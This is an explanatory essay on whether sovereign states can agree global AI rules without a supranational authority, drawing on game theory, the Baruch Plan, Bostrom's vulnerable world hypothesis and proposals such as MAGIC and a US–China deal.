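# Can sovereign states agree global rules for AI without a supranational authority?

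## What the question asks, and what kinds of rule are at stake

Global AI governance is the effort to make common rules for artificial intelligence across national borders. States have made such rules for aviation, trade, radio and nuclear material without a world government to impose them. Advanced AI is harder because the two leading countries, the United States and China, do not share a political creed and treat AI as a source of military and economic advantage over each other. The question is whether states like these can agree on rules and keep them, or whether they would first need universal values, a global institution with power over its members, or both. Some writers think only an authority above states would work. Others think the best hope is a deal between the United States and China, small groups of states, or a process in which all states take part as equals. Sceptics expect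 no rules in advance under any format.

*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* gives four reasons a state may have for taking an AI problem to the international level. Harm can spill over from the country where a developer works, companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, some governments lack the capacity to regulate on their own, and incompatible national rules make it hard to offer one system in many countries. The opposing view is that national rules suffice, provided the right countries write them. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes an approach that relies on the foreign effects of domestic law instead of multilateral agreement. A country might restrict exports of a part that everyone needs, such as advanced chips, or regulate a market so large that foreign companies follow its rules everywhere (the "Brussels effect", when the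 market is the European Union's). This view has some support, since only a few places have much capacity to develop AI (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, *Global AI governance*, 2024). But the approach gives a country little influence over a developer that needs neither the market nor the part, and no American or European statute governs what the Chinese military does with a Chinese model.

### Sovereignty, anarchy and authority above the state

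According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, the core meaning of sovereignty is supreme authority within a territory. It has an internal side, the right to command the people who live there, and an external side, freedom from interference by others. The external side matters most for international rules, because a sovereign state recognises no legal superior and is bound only by the rules it has accepted.

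If every state is in this position, no government stands above them. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, though they do not mean disorder by it. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argued that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to anyone else, and that the fear of a broken promise can block a deal that would leave everyone better off. Yet states under anarchy have agreed to arms control as well as entered arms races. Oye sought to explain why cooperation emerges in some cases and fails in others.

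On at least some subjects, a supranational authority can make or enforce decisions that bind even states that voted against them. European Union law is the standard example. Governments in the EU's Council pass most laws by a qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. The law then applies in the outvoted countries too, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that defies its judgments.

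Most international organisations have no such power. They are intergovernmental, meaning that their members keep the right to refuse their decisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopts technical standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic control, but a state that finds a standard impracticable can notify the organisation of how its own practice differs and continue with it. Any penalty comes from other states, which can refuse to recognise aircraft and crew certificates that fall below the minimum standards.

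Supranational authority can be limited to particular areas. EU members remain sovereign over defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, while EU law governs much of their trade policy. So someone could support a supranational authority for AI without supporting a world government. That authority might, for example, have power only over very large training runs.

A body's power is separate from the number of states that take part in it. Arrangements can be bilateral (between two states), minilateral (among a small chosen group, such as the G7 countries that began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023) or universal (open to all states). One universal example is the recommendation on the ethics of AI that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. That recommendation is not binding, whereas the EU has only 27 members but can outvote and fine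 a member government. Roberts and colleagues describe the existing arrangements as a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them.

### Three strategic problems

Whether states need an authority above them depends partly on what would tempt them to break a rule. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, has standard models of this temptation. Each table below shows two states, A and B, with two options each. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

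In a coordination problem both states want a common rule and need only pick one.

| | B uses standard X | B uses standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses standard X | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses standard Y | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Once both parties use standard X, either would be worse off switching alone, so the agreement is self-enforcing. Conventions on radio and air traffic are the usual examples. The parties may still disagree over which standard to use if party A would do slightly better under X and party B under Y. Game theorists call this variant the Battle of the Sexes.

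In an assurance problem, each state will restrain itself if it is sure that the other will.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The older name is the stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all hold their places. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay does better to chase the rabbit.

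In a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by cheating whatever the other does.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects but have only enough evidence for a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each is better off informing whatever the other does, so both inform and get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

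The assurance and prisoner's dilemma tables differ only in that each state's 3 and 4 are swapped, but the swap determines whether trust can make restraint the better choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the payoffs are real quantities and that A puts the chance that B will restrain itself at *p*. In the assurance problem, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better once *p* passes one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B.

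The answer to the main question may therefore differ from rule to rule. Coordination needs little more than a place to negotiate. Assurance needs good information about what the other side is doing, which might come from verification, meaning checks by one party that another is keeping an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, information alone is not enough, because even a state that knows its rival is complying would gain by cheating. The states also need a deterrent, either an authority that can punish cheating or, if they expect to face the same choice many times, the threat of retaliation. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argued that multilateral organisation can be a feasible and efficient solution to coordination problems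 but is a poor fit for problems where the parties are tempted to cheat.

Oye adds two situations in which the question does not arise. In "harmony", a state would restrain itself whatever others did, so no agreement is needed. In "deadlock", at least one state would rather race than accept mutual restraint, so an agreement cannot help.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, raised a serious objection to sorting issues in this way. He argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves two problems in sequence. States must first bargain, because any treaty could take many forms and they disagree about which they want. Once they have agreed, they face the temptation to cheat. If states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms at the start. On this account, a label such as "prisoner's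 dilemma" describes the temptation to cheat once a rule exists, and states must still bargain over the terms beforehand, even when that temptation is small.

### Five kinds of AI rule

"Rules for AI" covers very different commitments. The table lists five, ordered by how much a state must give up to accept each one.

| Kind of rule | What a state gives up | Closest strategic problem | What a cheat would gain |
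|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of incidents | Silence about some of its own failures | Coordination, with an element of assurance | It hears the other's warnings and keeps its own secrets |
| Common testing methods | Its preferred tests | Coordination, with a dispute over whose method wins | Quicker and cheaper approval for its own companies |
| Limits on military use | Certain weapons or uses | Prisoner's dilemma | A military edge over a rival that complies |
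| Controls on the spread of chips and models | Sales, and influence over buyers | Prisoner's dilemma among suppliers | The customers that others turn away |
| Limits on training more capable systems | Progress in the technology itself | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance, depending on the danger states see | A lead that the rival may be unable to close |

Incident warnings are the kind of rule on which Washington and Beijing have made some progress. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This was a modest step, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. Neither side loses anything by sharing a channel,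 but using it candidly is harder, because a warning can reveal a flaw, or a capability the other side did not know about. A government will be more willing to be candid if it expects the same in return.

Plans for the November dialogue in Shenzhen also included sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* finds strong benefits from international rules in areas including model evaluations, incident monitoring and protocols for managing risk. Agreeing on a test is mostly coordination, but applying it honestly is closer to assurance, because a government that fails its own companies' models puts those companies at a disadvantage if its rival passes every model.

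The temptation to cheat is much stronger with military limits. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theory benchmark for AI safety risks, includes a scenario about lethal autonomous weapons. If both states keep to verifiable limits, they stay at rough military parity and run less risk of accidental escalation. If one state builds the weapons while the other complies, the builder gains a decisive edge in the air, which is its best outcome, and the state that complied suffers its worst. The scenario was invented to fit a prisoner's dilemma, so it illustrates the temptation but doesn't measure it. States can still reach agreements in a prisoner's dilemma. As Fearon recounts, the political scientist Arthur Stein classed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as one, and those talks did produce agreements.

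Controls on spread apply to AI models and to compute, the processing power (in practice, specialised chips) that developers use to train and run those models. Each country that could supply either has a reason to free-ride on the others' restraint by selling to customers they refuse. The problem is worse for models, because once a developer has published one for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Between the United States and China, the situation looks closer to Oye's deadlock. American chip controls aim to slow China's AI development, and Roberts and colleagues report that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that the controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. It is hard to see what common rule on chips would suit both countries, unless it dealt only with third parties that neither wants to arm. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?*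 rates the benefits of international rules on chip distribution as lower or mixed.

Writers disagree most about limits on training, which would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The familiar argument is that such limits pose a prisoner's dilemma, because if one country stops, the other takes the lead. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that a race to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, is an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma. If there is a real chance that building such a system would start a war or that no one could control it, both countries would prefer that neither build it, though each would still want to race if the other did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes the same way. The distinction matters because Katzke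 and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake. If they are right, treaty penalties would not get states to cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence.

Two formal models suggest that either side could be right, depending on how much danger states see. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and vary the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence above that. When the perceived harm is low, both states race, especially if they are nearly level. When it is higher, the game can become one of assurance, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does. When it is higher still, each pauses whatever the other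 does. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, though they think it is growing. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of researchers, and a government may not share the researchers' estimate.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with a different model. Their players are two profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low,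 they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable but "pacing" is, meaning that a leader that has gone far enough ahead of safety stops until safety or its rival catches up. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, much as in the stag hunt. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

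In both models the two players have the same estimate of the danger, but real governments may not. If Washington feared losing control of such a system and Beijing did not, or the reverse, only the fearful government would face an assurance problem, and it would have good reason to expect the other to race.

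## The case that only a supranational authority will do

If a government expects its rival to race, a signed promise from that rival may not change its mind. Thomas Hobbes described the same difficulty between individuals in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that when two people without a government make a covenant, his term for an agreement to do something later, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because promises are weak against ambition, greed and anger. Any reasonable suspicion therefore cancels the covenant, unless a common power can force both parties to perform. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," Hobbes wrote, concluding that people should submit to a sovereign.

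Supporters of a supranational authority apply this reasoning to states, but Hobbes did not. He thought rulers were always armed and suspicious, with forts on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But their preparations for war also protected their subjects' work, so anarchy among states did not bring the misery it brought to individuals. Individuals were also roughly equal in that the weakest could kill the strongest, in secret or with help, while few seventeenth-century states could destroy another so easily. A weapon that could ruin a country in a day would remove much of this difference between states and individuals.

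Immanuel Kant went further than Hobbes but stopped short of proposing a world state. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that, according to reason, states should submit to common coercive laws, as individuals do. Because states did not want this, he proposed instead a growing federation of free states with no power to coerce its members. He also thought that laws lose force as the territory under them grows, and he expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Without coercion, he relied on the members being republics, which he argued would be slow to start wars because the citizens who had to consent would also suffer the hardships of war. This argument is little help with a rivalry between the United States and a one-party state.

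The atomic bomb revived the case for a world government. Writing in *The Atlantic* in November 1945, Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government with power over all military matters. He feared its tyranny, but he feared another war more. Bertrand Russell argued in 1946 that an international government must have a monopoly on atomic bombs and enough other weapons that no state could resist it. In those years he was willing to press the Soviet Union to join even at the risk of war.

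Einstein and Russell thought states ought to build such a government. In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that they will end up with one anyway, perhaps within 100 to 200 years. He thought that anarchy becomes less tolerable as weapons grow more destructive. He also thought that people and states denied recognition as equals keep fighting for it, so no arrangement would be stable until a world state guaranteed it to everyone. Countries could keep their governments and even their armies, provided that the world state held the monopoly on legitimate organised violence. Critics replied that leaders can choose otherwise. Even if Wendt is right, a world state that takes a century or more to form would come too late for the AI systems that companies are building now.

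### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends the argument to any dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, someone would soon have blown up a city, and others would have followed.

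Nick Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every determined individual or small group. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, with many people and states acting from self-interest and a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

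Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring devastation about.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Who causes the damage | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Nuclear bombs made from common materials | The few people who want to | Intensive policing in every country |
| Powerful actors gain from destructive acts | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | States | Global governance |
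| Small harms add up | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Very many people, each for a small gain | Global governance, so that every state does its part |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People who believe it is safe | More caution, if anyone suspects the danger |

Bostrom reaches his remedies by elimination. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing particular technologies can buy time. Changing people's motives will not work if one malicious person is enough to cause disaster. That leaves policing and governance. For policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones and AI checks the recordings. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. But policing at home does not restrain the state itself,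 and some states might refuse to police at all. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls also requires a way to make states comply. He gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible example, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Nobody knows how likely a black ball is. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the case for stronger governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

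A bigger gap in the argument is that "global governance" does not require an authority above states. Bostrom defines governance by what it achieves, which is reliable cooperation when the stakes are highest. Either a single dominant superpower or a set of treaties that states reliably kept would meet his definition. He acknowledges that states successfully tackled ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol. That treaty has a small supranational element, because a large majority of its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers and bind the rest, but any party can withdraw.

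Bostrom's main evidence that states fail without strong governance is nuclear weapons. States have never agreed to abolish them, even though everyone accepted the danger. But no state has used one in war since 1945, and Bostrom notes that strategists attribute much of this stability to submarines and other forces that could survive a first strike. How much luck this took is disputed. He cites one estimate that puts the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers below 50 per cent, but also scholars who think the risk was always very low. Anyone who agrees with those scholars has much less reason to want a supranational authority.

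The argument is also about a general ability to handle technologies nobody has thought of yet, though Bostrom accepts that narrower measures can protect against particular dangers. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, so for now it looks more like building a real atomic bomb than an easily made one. A dangerous model that anyone could download would be closer to the easily made bomb, and an agreement among a few powerful states would not be enough to control it.

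### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to creating such an authority in 1946. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed the previous December to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee to work out what the United States should propose to the commission. The committee's technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory.

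The advisers' report of March 1946 held that inspection alone would fail. Most of the steps towards nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors could not easily tell whether a state was using its plants to make weapons. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the advisers therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissionable raw material and carry out all dangerous work itself. States could still run power plants on "denatured" fuel, which the advisers wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. The Authority would spread its own plants across countries, so that if the scheme collapsed, no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil. The advisers estimated that a state that did so would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, giving the others time to respond.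 They proposed no formal punishments.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch thought a warning alone was not enough, and he put the warning period at between three months and a year, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that violators must face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council should be able to veto. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once controls were working, but it never gave a date.

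Washington reversed its position when it attacked the veto. Wu describes how American officials had looked for ways around the veto when governments were drafting the UN Charter, but kept it because the administration would not let others order its forces into action. Washington was now asking Moscow to accept a similar loss of control.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the agreement taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, committees would work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. The two sides thus disagreed about whether controls should come before disarmament, as the Americans wanted, or after it. Baruch's plan would start with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held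 only two cards, its uranium reserves and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

The Soviet position shifted somewhat that autumn. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But the proposal did not settle who would own the plants or whether the veto would apply. At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. It then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto, and the Council sent it back. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

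Historians disagree about why the plan failed. The Wilson Center account emphasises Soviet intentions. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Wu puts more weight on American mistakes, including too much faith in a technical scheme and too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian's suggestion that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. They themselves judge that its failure was "overdetermined". Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a mortal threat, and many American officials did not want to give up the bomb anyway.

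People at the time also disagreed about whether the veto mattered. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it did not, because the only serious punishment was war, and governments could go to war without a vote. If they were right, Baruch's authority would have lacked a force of its own, which Hobbes thought essential, and would have depended on the armies of its strongest members, one of which was the most likely violator. Moscow could also judge from the vote of ten to none roughly how often it would lose under majority rule. Supporters of an authority can reply that the arms race that followed was the result of not having one. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, and that AI differs from it because private companies do most of the work and monitoring is harder.

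### A single authority or laboratory for AI

The closest AI equivalent is the body that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Definitions of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, vary, but a common one is a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *MAGIC* argues that testing a finished system comes too late, because it may gain dangerous abilities during training, so someone has to monitor the training and be able to stop it. One secure facility would therefore do all the most advanced work, and everyone else would have to stay below a compute limit. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations per training run, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue, and members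 would share the benefits of the facility's research.

MAGIC would rely on its member governments to enforce its monopoly. Each would make the cloud companies on its territory block larger runs, and members would check on one another. They would also refuse to sell advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how members would vote, so it is unclear whether the consortium could overrule any of them. They also set political feasibility aside, though they imagine that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national bans. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a similar consortium alongside a global cap on compute.

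A shared laboratory need not have a monopoly. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the world's largest particle collider, but it cannot stop a country from building a bigger one. Members of an "AI CERN" modelled on it would contribute money but give up almost no power. They could also keep their own projects, so the laboratory would not end a race to develop AI.

Some recent proposals would bind countries that never agreed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence worldwide. They would have member states destroy a dangerous data centre if a country outside the treaty refused to shut it down. This is nearer to Russell's position than to Baruch's, because a coalition of states would use force against a country that had no vote.

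| Proposal | What states would give up | Who would act against a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | Fissionable material and all dangerous nuclear work | Other states, probably by war |
| Baruch Plan | Control of dangerous nuclear work, and the veto over punishment | The Security Council, by majority |
| Gromyko's proposal | Atomic weapons | Each state's own courts, and a Security Council with the veto |
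| MAGIC | The right to train, or to let companies train, models above the limit | Member governments, through domestic law and export controls |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Work towards superintelligence, whether or not the state has joined | The treaty's members, by force if necessary |

Recent diplomacy has moved away from supranational authority. *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies of various kinds, but observes that states increasingly prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, accepts part of the difficulty in *Cold War to Code War*, which takes the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity.

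### Tyranny, capture and delay

People living under a bad national government can flee to neighbouring countries, whose example also shows that other arrangements are possible. Bostrom concedes that a world government would lack these safeguards, and that if a pernicious ideology or interest group took it over, political progress might end for good. The usual reply, that the authority can be limited to one subject, works better for uranium than for AI. The Atomic Development Authority would have had no say over taxes or schools, and Bostrom's argument requires only enough power to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilisation. But if AGI can do most of the work that people do, including the work of soldiers and police, the only body that has it will have power far beyond its formal mandate.

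A government or faction would also have reason to try to capture such a body. The 1946 advisers tried to guard against this by spreading the plants among countries, and Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though they note that it would be harder to secure. Spreading the sites gives less protection with AI, because a government that seized a nuclear plant still had perhaps a year's work ahead of it, whereas one that seized a finished model would need only the chips to run it. Outsiders might also be slow to notice that one faction had taken control, because MAGIC's scientists would face prison for leaks and the consortium would vet its research before sharing it even with member countries.

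Creating a supranational authority would also take time. The UN talks on atomic energy lasted more than three years and produced no treaty. An AI authority would also have to keep lowering its compute limit as developers learned to do more with less compute, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many separate groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility. Bostrom, however, sees the slowness of diplomacy as a reason for states to build the institution before they need it, since agreement may take decades and a new danger might leave only days to respond. A shock can speed up diplomacy, as it did when the United States went from Hiroshima to the Baruch Plan in ten months, but Hiroshima also sped up the Soviet bomb programme.

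The hardest objection concerns how the authority could come into being. The United States and China would hand their best AI systems to a common body only if they trusted each other, and governments with that much trust could probably keep an ordinary treaty. The best reply is that trust may not last. Two governments that trust each other today might want to bind their successors, and they might find it easier to agree once on an institution than to renegotiate every rule. European governments did something like this when they accepted majority voting, but they did it gradually and were already close partners, and Britain was still able to leave. An AI authority could prevent its members from leaving only if they had no comparable systems of their own, which would leave them little protection against the authority itself.

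## The case that a deal between the United States and China is enough

Keeping an ordinary treaty takes less trust than handing over a country's best AI systems. The United States and China will have to deal with each other for decades, so each could respond to a broken promise by abandoning its own restraint. If both expect that, keeping an agreement may serve each country better than breaking it, even if their governments dislike each other. The two countries also do most of the world's frontier AI development, so an agreement between them to limit training would cover most of the work it needs to cover.

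### Why rivals might keep a promise

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested the first part of this argument with computer tournaments. He asked game theorists to write programs that would play a prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. Tit for Tat, by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries in the first tournament, and it won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again.

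Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it won Axelrod's tournaments on total points because it settled into long runs of cooperation with other programs and none could exploit it for long. This may be less reassuring to a government that cares mostly about staying ahead of its rival. But in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod found a similar pattern among people who were trying to defeat each other. On the Western Front in the First World War, British and German units that faced each other for weeks often stopped shooting to kill, and fired back if the other side broke the truce. These truces broke down when commanders ordered raids on the enemy's trenches.

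Robert Keohane made a related argument about governments in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that economic cooperation among rich countries could survive the decline of American dominance, even if every state was selfish. Many scholars had thought that this cooperation depended on American dominance and would decay with it. Keohane thought it could continue because international institutions are useful to their members. Even without the power to compel anyone, they let governments see what the others are doing and make each new deal easier to negotiate, and a government that cheats still damages its reputation with partners it will need later.

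Axelrod and Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that cooperation depends on how far the players' interests overlap, how much the future matters to them (the "shadow of the future") and how many of them there are. The number of players matters because retaliation works only if states can identify the cheat and punish it without hurting those that complied. This favours an agreement between two states, since each has only one suspect and there are no other members for retaliation to hurt.

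### How long cheating can stay hidden

Game theorists can calculate how much the future has to matter. The four possible payoffs in one round of a prisoner's dilemma have standard letters:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a state gets if it cheats while the other complies.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both comply.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets if it complies while the other cheats.

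In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is the largest payoff, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. Delta (δ), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if a government is impatient or thinks the contest may soon end.

Suppose that each state complies until the other cheats and then races for ever, which is a harsher policy than Tit for Tat. A state that always complies gets *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which adds up to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

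*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating in the first round. The bottom is that gain plus *R* − *P*, the loss in each later round. *S* drops out because a state that cheats first never receives it. Axelrod's tournaments used *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, so each round has to count for at least half as much as the one before. If δ is 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

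This assumes that the other state discovers the cheating after one round, but a secret training run might stay hidden for longer. If discovery takes *k* rounds, the cheat collects *T* in each of them and *P* afterwards. That is worth *T*(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ*P*/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the same payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the agreement survives a lag of six rounds and fails at seven.

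| Rounds before discovery (*k*) | δᵏ | Value of cheating | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 36.1 | 30 |

Patience and inspection can partly substitute for each other. If governments were more patient, with δ at 0.95, the same agreement would survive a detection lag of 13 rounds. The theory doesn't fix the length of a round, but if a round in the earlier example lasted a month, each government would need to find a hidden project within half a year. This would not necessarily require an inspectorate above both states, since Washington and Moscow checked their nuclear treaties partly with their own satellites.

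The calculation also holds only if the victim can still retaliate once it finds out. If one round of cheating wins the contest for good, the cheat receives *T* forever, so cheating is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and complying *R*/(1 − δ). Since *T* is larger than *R*, cheating is the better choice however patient the state is. With a δ of 0.9, cheating is worth 50 and complying 30. With a δ of 0.99, the values are 500 and 300, so a longer future makes cheating more attractive. Axelrod and Keohane recognised this difficulty in military affairs, where a successful surprise attack may leave nobody able to hit back, though in trade retaliation is nearly always possible.

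Limits on training could turn out to be like either case. A small lead in chatbots is a commercial matter that a rival can respond to, but a lead in systems that speed up their own development might become permanent before the rival noticed. The incentive to comply can return, however, if the winner might lose control of what it has built. With a δ of 0.9 and a disaster worth −20 in every later round, complying is the better choice once the winner's risk of disaster passes about 9 per cent. If the disaster is worth 0, the threshold is about 44 per cent. These payoffs are arbitrary, but the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh lead to a similar conclusion.

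### Why a long future also delays agreement

So far the argument has taken the terms of the deal as given. Fearon modelled the bargaining over them as a war of attrition. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers, hoping the other will give in first, and both go without cooperation in the meantime.

A simple example shows why a long future makes states hold out. Suppose one deal gives A 4 points a round and B 2, another gives A 2 and B 4, and each gets 1 point a round until they agree. B can accept the worse deal now, or hold out for one round and then accept it if A has not given in. B loses 1 point by holding out, but if A gives in, B gains 2 extra points in every later round. So B should hold out if it thinks the chance of A giving in is above (1 − δ)/(2δ).

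| Weight on the next round (δ) | Chance of A giving in that justifies holding out |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

If *T* is still 5 and *P* is still 1, then 0.75 is also the lowest δ at which B would keep the worse deal after signing it. The patience that leads B to keep a deal therefore also leads it to hold out for better terms, and the same is true of A.

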